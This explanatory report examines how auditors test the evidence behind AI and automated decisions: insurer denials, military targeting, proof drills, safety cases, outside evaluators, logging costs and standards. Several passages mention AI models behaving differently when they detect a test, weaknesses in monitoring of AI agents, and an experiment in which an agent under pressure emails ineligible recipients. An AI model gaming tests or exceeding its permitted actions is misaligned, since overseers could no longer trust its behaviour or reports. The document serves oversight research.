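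UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations. Its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) adds that the reversal figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. According to its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), only physicians can refuse care, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, and they use the tool to plan patients' discharge and to help set the date of the next review. Even on this account, the tool could influence when a patient faced a possible refusal. An examiner could test this by comparing review dates with nH Predict's estimated discharge dates.

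To estimate the error rate more precisely, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all denials, without knowing which patients had appealed. They would need the medical notes available at the time, the coverage rules and the physician's reasons for each denial. If they found 60 mistakes in 400 denials, the error rate would be 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 19 per cent. To find out whether nH Predict contributed to the mistakes, the examiner would also need the tool's estimate for each patient and a record of who saw it.

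UnitedHealth has offered claims data and a sample of administrative records. The sample could support an overall error rate only if the company did not select cases that favour it. A court has also ordered UnitedHealth to name the reviewers for 300 patients, but the same condition applies because the order does not specify how to choose the patients.

Comparing results over time would also help. According to a Senate report cited in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the company behind it in 2019. This increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show how many denials were wrong, because the insurer may previously have paid for care that patients did not need.

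### Whether a person really reviewed the case

UnitedHealth's defence depends on what its doctors did before they signed a refusal. The company says about 122 medical directors work for the subsidiary that handles these reviews. If each works 1,800 hours a year, together they work about 220,000 hours. They could then spend more than two hours on each denial if they issued 100,000 a year, but only 13 minutes if they issued a million. The actual time per denial would be lower, because these doctors also review cases that they approve, and the subsidiary serves other insurers.

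Review software can measure how long each review takes by recording when someone opens and closes a case. At the example hospital, an average note of 10 kilobytes contains about 1,700 words, which take nearly seven minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A doctor who signs after 12 seconds has not read the whole note, though they may have read a summary or already know the patient. An examiner should look at the full spread of times, because a few long reviews can raise the average even when most take seconds.

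In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company documents, that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described approving refusals in batches without opening the files. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, to match treatments with diagnosis codes. It also said the system did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. The average is strong evidence that doctors did not read each patient's file, but it does not show how many refusals were wrong, since a mismatch between codes may need little medical judgment.

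The accusation against the Israeli army is more serious, but outsiders have less evidence to check it against. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, and sources said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said staff had checked a random sample of several hundred targets and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

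The army replied that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. Logs of how long analysts spent reviewing each target and which intelligence they opened could help settle the dispute.

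To judge whether a review was independent, the examiner needs to know what appeared on the screen and in what order, as well as how long the review took. If the software displays a recommendation in large type and puts the medical notes behind a link, the examiner can use a log of opened documents to see how often reviewers opened the notes. Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the recommendation provides better evidence, but makes every review slower.

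An override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. It means little without the system's error rate. Suppose 10 per cent of an insurer's automated recommendations to refuse care are wrong, and reviewers change 1 per cent of all these recommendations. Even if every change is correct, they catch only a tenth of the mistakes. A high override rate is not necessarily reassuring either. In a 2006 review of earlier studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts. That could mean the clinicians were careless, or that many of the alerts were useless.

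### Planting errors for reviewers to find

A seeded test directly measures whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airports have long used such tests, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. An insurer could take 100 old cases in which independent doctors agree that the patient needed care, attach to each a false recommendation to refuse care, and mix them into reviewers' ordinary work over several months. The software would have to withdraw each planted case after the decision, so that nobody received a false refusal.

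Suppose the reviewers catch 62 of the 100 planted errors. The 95 per cent interval is then about 52 to 71 per cent. This is good evidence against a claim that they catch 80 per cent of errors, but it does not rule out 70 per cent. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side, the insurer would need roughly 360 planted errors.

If 10 per cent of the system's real recommendations to refuse are wrong, and reviewers miss 38 per cent of those, then 3.8 of every 100 such recommendations will lead to a wrongful refusal. Using the interval for the catch rate gives a range of about 2.9 to 4.8. The insurer should also plant cases in which refusal was the right answer, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 100 planted errors.

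A laboratory experiment suggests that such tests could show AI errors misleading even experienced reviewers. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the rating was correct. When it was wrong, this fell to about 20 per cent for the least experienced readers and 46 per cent for the most experienced. They knew they were taking part in a study, so they might perform differently in a busy clinic.

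### Recording who approved an agent's work

A seeded test measures reviewers in general, but an investigator may need to know who approved a particular decision. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, propose a standard record for this, designed mainly for AI agents that write code. When an agent finishes a job, software outside the agent's control signs a record that identifies the agent's software, gives the start and finish times, and can include hashes of the detailed logs. The record must name an owner who is accountable for the result, and may also name human reviewers. A company could block any change whose record names no reviewer.

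The worked examples show that a name in the record may prove little. In one, Ada is both owner and reviewer. In another, an agent works with nobody watching, so the record names Ada as the owner but has no reviewer. Two others give a team's shared email address as the owner. The format has no standard field for how long a review took or what the reviewer read, although a company could add its own.

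Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that the record is true or complete, and they report no results from a working system. They also point out that logging and human oversight are separate duties under the EU's AI Act. From December 2027, operators of stand-alone high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that these people must catch.

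### How operators can distort the results

Some distortions are unintentional. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. A test seeded with many errors may therefore make reviewers seem more alert than they are in ordinary work. Operators can also distort each measure deliberately.

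| Measure | How an operator could improve the figure | How an examiner could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate from outcomes | Exclude difficult patients or choose a lenient definition of error | Fix the population and definition before seeing any results |
| Error rates by group | Merge a badly served group with a larger one | Choose the groups independently and ask for the number of cases in each |
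| Reversals on appeal | Settle strong appeals early, or make appealing harder | Sample all decisions, including those nobody appealed |
| Time per case | Keep files open while staff do other work | Check which documents reviewers opened and how many cases were open at once |
| Override rate | Tell staff to make a quota of harmless changes | Check whether the changes were correct and affected anyone |
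| Record of what the reviewer saw | Make staff click through every page without reading it | Compare the time on each page with its length, and question reviewers about recent cases |
| Seeded test | Warn reviewers or plant obvious errors | Write the cases independently and keep their timing secret |
| Named approval | Fill in the reviewer's name automatically | Compare approvals with staff rotas and login records |

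## How outside examiners test an operator's evidence

An operator can have good measurements of its system's accuracy and still be unable to account for a particular decision. An examiner can test this most simply by choosing a decision and asking the operator for its record.

### The proof drill

In March 2026 Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager writing in a personal capacity, proposed making that request a regular exercise in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. The examiner picks one recent case in which an AI system's output changed something important, such as a patient's priority, and sets a deadline. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point, adjusted for the risk involved. The operator must then produce a file containing:

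- the input, the output, the action that followed and any human edits, all with times;
- the model version, instructions and main settings in force at the time, and the approvals for important changes;
- the source of each input that shaped the outcome, in a form the examiner can check;
- the person responsible for the case, the checks that took place, how the system was performing in that period, and any changes made afterwards.

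An independent reviewer tries to follow the case from start to finish using only this file. If something is missing, the operator assigns someone to fix the gap, and the examiner tests again.

Suppose an examiner comes to the example hospital at 9 a.m. on a Monday, names the patient who died and asks for the file within 72 hours. The hospital can supply the five items in its log within minutes. Its engineers find the current prompt, but nobody recorded when it last changed. They copy the admission note from the patient-record system, but staff corrected that note the day after the patient arrived. By Thursday the hospital can show the score it recorded and how its software works now, but not the text or prompt the model received.

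The examiner should count the corrected note as a missing input, even if the engineers have been helpful. With a full decision record and deposited hourly roots, the examiner could have checked the whole case in one afternoon.

Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of weak controls, not as proof of wrongdoing. The prompt's history may be missing because no engineer thought to save it. A pass is also limited evidence, because a hospital can keep perfect records of a bad score.

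One drill will expose a gap that affects every case, but it can easily miss one that affects only some. If the hospital could not reconstruct 10 per cent of its cases, the examiner would need 29 drills for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. As with re-runs, the examiner should choose the cases. Lawsuits often concern old decisions, so some drills should use cases near the end of the period for which the hospital must keep their records.

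A short deadline also leaves less time to invent evidence, though three days is enough to rewrite one note. Bouzoukas bases the idea on cybersecurity exercises and gives no results from trials with AI systems.

### What each level of access reveals

An examiner with the lowest level of access can only question the system and read its answers. At the example hospital, they could submit invented notes to see whether a mention of anxiety lowers the score, but they could not tell whether the ward's patients get the same model or whether managers already knew about the problem. Some language models also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of the dangers its models pose, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

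Examiners can use documents and interviews to learn what an organisation knew. The biosecurity research group SecureBio received an unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material for a review of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks. Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), a Japanese news article. Written answers can also affect how much weight examiners should give a test. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made the non-profit METR more confident that the results of its GPT-5 tests were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

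At this level the examiner still depends on the organisation to hand over the right documents and on its staff to answer honestly. Comparing the documents with the staff's answers helps. For example, a nurse's email complaining about missed alerts can disprove a hospital manager's claim that nobody ever complained about them.

With the weights and source code, the examiner can re-run old cases, change the inputs freely and find the instruction that cuts off long notes. But these files don't show how doctors used the scores, and the examiner needs attestation or a hash recorded at the time to know that the hospital was running them. Attacking a live system can reveal faults that its engineers have not documented. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

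Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives authorities access in a similar order. Suppliers of high-risk systems must give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data that their work requires. An authority can demand source code only with a reasoned request. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted tests and checks based on the supplier's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The authority must keep what it sees confidential. Private claimants, such as the patient's family, cannot use the article.

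The article does not mention model weights, so it is unclear whether they count as source code or as data. This is a serious gap for language models. The same uncertainty affects the software lists of American grid companies.

Readers of an audit report need to know how much access the auditors had. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading AI developers. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking meant to withstand deliberate deception by the company. A week spent reading the example hospital's documents would rank near the bottom of such a scale, even if the auditors found nothing wrong.

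### Joining evidence to a claim

Genuine records alone do not show that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks one broad claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each, and should state the remaining doubts.

The example hospital's broad claim might be that its score is acceptably safe for deciding when to alert a ward about a new patient. A short safety case could look like this:

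| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The scores match patients' real risk | Over a year, the average score was close to the share of patients who deteriorated | An average can hide errors at particular scores |
| The ward uses the model that the hospital tested | The hash of the weights matches the test report | The hash does not cover the prompt or the code that shortens notes |
| A threshold of 0.40 catches enough patients at risk | In a test on old cases, the model flagged 85 per cent of those who deteriorated | Staff may have corrected the old notes after the patients got worse |
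| Staff still assess patients who trigger no alert | A written policy and training records | Nobody has measured whether staff follow the policy |

The argument fails at the first row. In the earlier example, 59 per cent of patients who scored around 0.31 deteriorated, when the model predicted about 31 per cent. If that holds for all 3,000 patients with such scores, about 840 more of them deteriorated than predicted. Across all 200,000 scores, those extra cases raise the overall rate by only 0.42 percentage points, so the yearly average would still look good.

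The third row then fails too, because the hospital chose 0.40 assuming that a score of 0.31 meant a 31 per cent risk. The second row can still hold, but it then shows only that the hospital consistently ran a badly calibrated model. The safety of patients like the one who died therefore depends on the staff policy, the claim with the weakest evidence.

An examiner also has to judge whether a claim is true separately from whether the argument for it is good. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's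 report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic's August report is laid out much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, contains eight main claims, several with subclaims, and a list of limitations. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not usually make structured claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. The hospital's claims are much easier to test, because doctors can count how many patients deteriorated.

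### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Other industries have long used safety cases. British nuclear operators must produce one for any operation that may affect safety. Train operators in Britain had to produce them from 1994 until 2006, when safety certificates replaced them. European standards still require them for railway signalling, and the Ministry of Defence requires them for military equipment.

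One of the ministry's own safety cases shows how the method can fail. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards it identified unresolved. The defence company QinetiQ, which was meant to be the independent adviser, supported the work without properly checking it.

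Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that the method encourages confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Leveson would have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Defenders reply that any approval process can suffer from this bias, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a version in which authors must look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim could be false, and record how they dealt with each one.

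That reply works only if somebody has the time and motive to find uncomfortable doubts. At the example hospital, the team that built the model would normally write the safety case, and they might not think to check scores around 0.31 separately. An outsider should therefore write the list of doubts, or at least add to it. Researchers have published little experimental evidence on whether safety cases, with or without defeaters, make systems safer.

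### Who pays, who publishes and who redacts

QinetiQ's failure shows that calling an adviser independent is not enough. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. The same announcement gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably:

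| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk team, normally without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | A handful of models and selected tests and records, for six weeks | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it | Transluce controls the report but cannot publish results about internal-only models | Two reports, using staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently |
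| Redaction | Only for agreed categories, but Anthropic decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI pays for the computing and had to approve the staff Transluce sent. It adds that the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms on redaction and staff conversations, and compares Goodfire's role to contract work because Goodfire's findings are mainly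 for OpenAI's researchers.

Anthropic hasn't settled how outside evaluation should be paid for either. It pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation, but says the money should eventually come from a shared fund or the government. It is also discussing arrangements in which METR and other non-profits would pay for some of the work themselves.

METR's October review shows that outside examiners can criticise an operator even without good terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards. They doubted that the report's methods would reliably detect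 a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR saw far more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a larger study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where they would most want to check it.

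Deeper access may make this problem more common, because the evaluator's best evidence will more often be secret. An evaluator who sees the full text can at least report whether the cuts were reasonable. In a March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) read five passages that were missing from the public version and assessed the reasons for withholding each.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. The October review shows that such ties do not prevent unwelcome findings, but the objection about access is harder to answer because METR has no legal power to return if Anthropic asks it to leave.

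OpenAI's arrangement has drawn stronger complaints. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but less justified for a finding that a test was badly designed.

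### What would differ at a bank or a hospital

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom supervisors station inside the largest banks. Those examiners have a legal right to be there, so a bank cannot remove them over a critical finding. National banks in the United States pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees to the OCC. These fees put less pressure on examiners than an ordinary audit fee puts on an auditor, because the bank cannot withhold the money or choose a friendlier examiner. But the reports are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them, so the public usually learns less from a bank examination than from METR's reviews unless the regulator takes formal action.

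A hospital's position is closer to that of an AI developer. Most American hospitals pay the Joint Commission, a private non-profit, to inspect and accredit them, and they can choose another accreditor. Federal law keeps most of the inspection reports from the public. If the example hospital hired its own auditor to examine the risk score, it could also set the audit's scope and decide whether to release the report, unless a regulator or court intervened.

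The examiner would also need different material. METR assesses whether a developer's models could cause a catastrophe, and it can do much of that without customer data. An examiner investigating one patient's death needs the kind of customer data that Anthropic excludes, because the patient's note is the model's input. If the hospital used a supplier's cloud service, an evaluator with the kind of access METR has might be able to study the model's training and safeguards in detail but not read the text that produced the score of 0.31.

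## What evidence costs, and why operators struggle to produce it

An outside examiner can test only the evidence an operator has kept. For a system as small as the example hospital's, most of that evidence is cheap to produce, so the reasons it is missing are mainly organisational.

### A year's bill for the example hospital

The bill depends on these assumptions:

- The hospital produces 200,000 scores a year, each in a single pass through a model with 7 billion weights.
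- A decision record takes up 20 kilobytes. Half of that is the admission note, and the rest is the prompt, settings, hashes and staff actions.
- The proofs have the speeds and sizes that Anchuri and colleagues give for a model of the same size, running on one consumer graphics card.
- Storage costs 3 cents per gigabyte per month, and renting such a card costs 30 cents an hour. Both are round figures for illustration.

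| Evidence | One score | 200,000 scores | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decision records | 20 kilobytes | 4 gigabytes | About $1.50 |
| Lighter proofs, which check random paths through the network | 5.8 milliseconds, 3.4 megabytes | 19 minutes, 680 gigabytes | About $245 |
| Full zero-knowledge proofs | 388 seconds, 183 kilobytes | 900 days, 37 gigabytes | About $6,500 |

To fit 900 days of work into a year, the hospital would need two or three cards running constantly.

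The figures for the lighter proofs are rough. The dimensions that Anchuri and colleagues report imply a text of only 64 tokens, while an average admission note has about 2,000. If the time grew in proportion to the text's length, a year's commitments would take about 10 hours instead of 19 minutes. But ordinary compression software halved the main part of each proof, which would reduce the 680 gigabytes to about 370.

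Full proofs have become faster. Anthropic's November prototype, FlashProve, takes about 18 seconds per note. At that speed, a year's proofs would occupy one H100 chip for 42 days and cost about $3,000, assuming $3 an hour. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) had put proofs of this kind in a category for technology that needs roughly five to ten more years, and found that none of four large vendors offered them. FlashProve suggests that the five-to-ten-year estimate was too cautious.

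When the examiner is allowed to see the weights, recalculating a model's output is still faster than producing or checking a proof of it. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), proving one block of a language model took about 41 seconds, while recalculating the block took 0.09 seconds. Even checking the finished proof took about 0.2 seconds, more than twice as long as recalculating.

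Saving plain records reliably also takes some computing. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system that decides whether an AI agent may act and gives no answer until its database has stored the record. On one laptop, storing the record took about 45 per cent of the server's time for each decision. One customer could get about 58 decisions a second without long delays, and at that rate the hospital's whole year would take about an hour.

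Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, such as database crashes and full disks, and found no returned decision missing from the log. With a faster setting that does not wait for the disk, the log lost seven decisions in crashes after the agent's software had already received them, and the remaining chain of hashes still looked intact. By default, the product lets an agent act when the recorder is down and only notes the gap, so the operator has to know to choose the stricter setting.

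Doctors' time would be the most expensive item on the hospital's bill. If two doctors each reviewed 200 patients with scores near 0.31, at 15 minutes a patient and $150 an hour, the review would cost $15,000, more than twice the cost of proving every score for a year.

### When one decision takes thousands of passes

A language model makes one pass through its network for each token it writes. Suppose the hospital replaced its score with an agent that takes 10 steps and writes 500 tokens at each. Every decision would then need 5,000 passes. If each pass needed a full proof taking 388 seconds, one decision would take 22 days to prove, and proving a year's decisions would require about 12,300 graphics cards running all year. The lighter proofs would take up 17 gigabytes per decision, or 3,400 terabytes a year.

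Plain records grow much more slowly because the operator saves the text and not the calculation. Even if replies from other software made each record ten times as large, the year's records would fill only 40 gigabytes.

Five thousand separate proofs is a worst case, because software can process many tokens together once the text exists. If the agent read and wrote 25,000 tokens for each decision, and FlashProve maintained its reported speed of 110 tokens a second, each decision would take just under four minutes to prove. One or two H100 chips could then prove the whole year's decisions.

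Sampling also reduces the computing needed for proofs. If 1 per cent of decisions are bad, the hospital would need 299 checks of its single-pass scores, which would take 32 hours to prove instead of 900 days. The agent's worst case would need about 18 cards instead of 12,300.

But a random sample would have only a 0.15 per cent chance of including the patient who died, so the hospital would have to prove that patient's score separately, using the saved input.

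### Evidence that only the supplier holds

An operator that uses a supplier's cloud service doesn't hold the model's weights, and the supplier may not keep its copy of each exchange for long. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. It never logs exchanges covered by a zero-retention agreement, which some customers have. A hospital might sensibly choose such an agreement to protect its patients' privacy, but the only record of each exchange would then be the hospital's own.

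Suppliers also withdraw models on their own timetable. OpenAI gave about six months' notice before it shut down the widely used model text-davinci-003 in January 2024.

A contract could require the supplier to announce every change, keep old versions for as long as a lawsuit is possible, and re-run disputed cases on request. But a single hospital has little power to negotiate such terms with a supplier that serves millions of customers. A national health service or a large group of hospitals would have a better chance.

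Another remedy is escrow. Software buyers sometimes ask a supplier to deposit its source code with a neutral company, which releases it if the supplier closes. A supplier could deposit a model's weights in the same way, along with the software needed to run them. Suppliers can reasonably object that the weights may be their most valuable asset, and that every extra copy increases the risk of theft.

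A supplier could instead deposit only a hash and promise to preserve the weights itself. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That promise gives a hospital no right to a re-run, and it ends if the company closes, which is when an operator would most need escrow.

### Deleting data and keeping evidence

Privacy law can require an operator to delete data that a court has ordered it to keep. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. It did not affect the company's services for large businesses and universities, or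 customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI appealed, arguing that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy promises.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement recorded in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had named. The agreement does not explain the European exception, but privacy law is the likely reason.

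Both sides give partisan accounts of the continuing fight over the logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, and the company eventually had to make 20 million available with identifying details removed or masked. In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and hiding tools that could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that their lawyer, Steven Lieberman, accused the company of two years of "misrepresentations".

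Regulators can also act against an operator for keeping too much data. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) cites a 2022 case in which Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for storing excessive information about people's deletion requests in its logs. The GDPR lets an organisation keep data that it needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal duty, and hospitals usually have to keep medical records for years. But the mere possibility of a lawsuit would be a weak reason to keep a complete record of an agent's work indefinitely.

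One partial solution is to delete the content and keep its hash. The chain or tree contains only the hash, while the operator stores the record elsewhere with its salt, a long random number that the software added before hashing. To delete the record, the operator destroys both the record and the salt.

The later hashes still match, so an examiner can confirm that the log once contained a record at that position. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, discusses this method in its guidelines on blockchains and warns that the hash itself counts as personal data (EDPB, 2026). Once the salt is deleted, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, as long as the salt never leaked and the hash method remains secure. The law firm Slaughter and May complains that the guidelines don't make clear when hashing makes data anonymous.

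An operator can also encrypt each record and later destroy the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases the encrypted content of old entries, keeps the fact and outcome of each decision, and logs the erasure as a new event. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that if the software derives each record's key from a master key, destroying only the record's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the master key can recreate it. They do not claim that destroying keys always satisfies the GDPR.

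The main objection is that deleting the content destroys most of the evidence. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) acknowledges that an auditor can then no longer reconstruct the context of the decision. If the hospital deleted the dead patient's note, nobody could re-run the case or test the sentence about anxiety. Without the salt, even a family with its own copy of the note could not prove that the copy matched the hash. The hospital could reduce this problem by giving patients their record and its salt before deleting its own copies.

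### Reasons not to look for faults

Suppose the hospital's staff had checked patients with scores near 0.31 and found that 59 per cent of them deteriorated. The family's lawyers could demand the result and use it to show that managers knew about the fault. If nobody had run the check, that evidence would not exist. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the hospital not to run it, even though it could save patients.

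Records can also help the operator that keeps them, as Tesla's lawyer said of the company's crash data. But the operator has to decide whether to keep them before it knows which side they will help.

A safe harbour would reduce this problem by limiting how others can use a voluntary test against the organisation that ran it. American lending law already has one. Under Regulation B, borrowers and regulators generally cannot use the results of a lender's voluntary test of its own compliance if the test creates new information and the lender corrects any likely violation. A 2005 federal law similarly protects safety analyses that American hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but not the medical records behind them.

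In the hospital example, such a rule could hide the best evidence that the patient's score was too low. A narrower rule could protect the hospital's report but still require the hospital to hand over the scores and outcomes, so that the family's expert could repeat the calculation. A regulator could also make the check compulsory, and then a hospital would gain nothing by avoiding it.

### Late technical standards

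The AI Act leaves the technical details of logging to standards, which are late. The draft European standard on logging went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date of 12 February 2025, according to *prEN 18229-1* (2026) from CEN, a European standards body. An international standard on the same subject was further along, but neither was final in June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

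The missing standards were a stated reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The first new standard, on quality management, came into force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act only after the European Commission has reviewed that standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

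To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation goes well. CEN and CENELEC (2025) called this exceptional and temporary. But comments from the consultation must then wait for the next version. The first edition of the logging standard could therefore come out without requiring operators to save the exact input, even if someone had pointed out the omission.

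A hospital can save the text its model receives without waiting for a standard. Suppliers have a better excuse for waiting, because they would have to rebuild their logging for thousands of customers if they guessed the format wrong.

### Too few examiners

Apollo Research's assessment at a single company, OpenAI, takes six people four months. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If each had one AI system, and two people spent two weeks a year examining it, the country would need about 520 full-time examiners. The examiners would need to understand both medicine and machine learning, and suppliers would compete to hire them.

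Hospitals could share a laboratory that runs proof drills, re-runs and seeded tests for its members. But a good result at one hospital does not guarantee a good result at another, as the tests of Epic's sepsis model showed. The laboratory could use the same staff and software for every hospital, but would still have to test each hospital's system on that hospital's patients. Its members would also fund it, which could make it reluctant to criticise them.

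### An experiment with a small firm

Small firms can have the same legal duties as large ones but far fewer people to meet them. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff, a compliance consultant who came two days a month, and no security team. An AI agent had to email quarterly results to existing clients who were classed as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 of the 415 fictional people in the firm's database met all three conditions. A simulated manager then sent up to six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, but never gave permission to break a rule.

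In one set of runs, the agent's instructions included the three conditions. In another, they described the agent only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. In a third set, Voroshilov added four controls: a stated purpose, a search tool that refused ineligible contacts, a log of what the agent was allowed to do and what it did, and a check before each email.

| Set-up | Runs that searched too widely | Runs that emailed ineligible people | Recipients in a run |
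|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 14 or 31 |
| Conditions not stated | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 0 to 220 |
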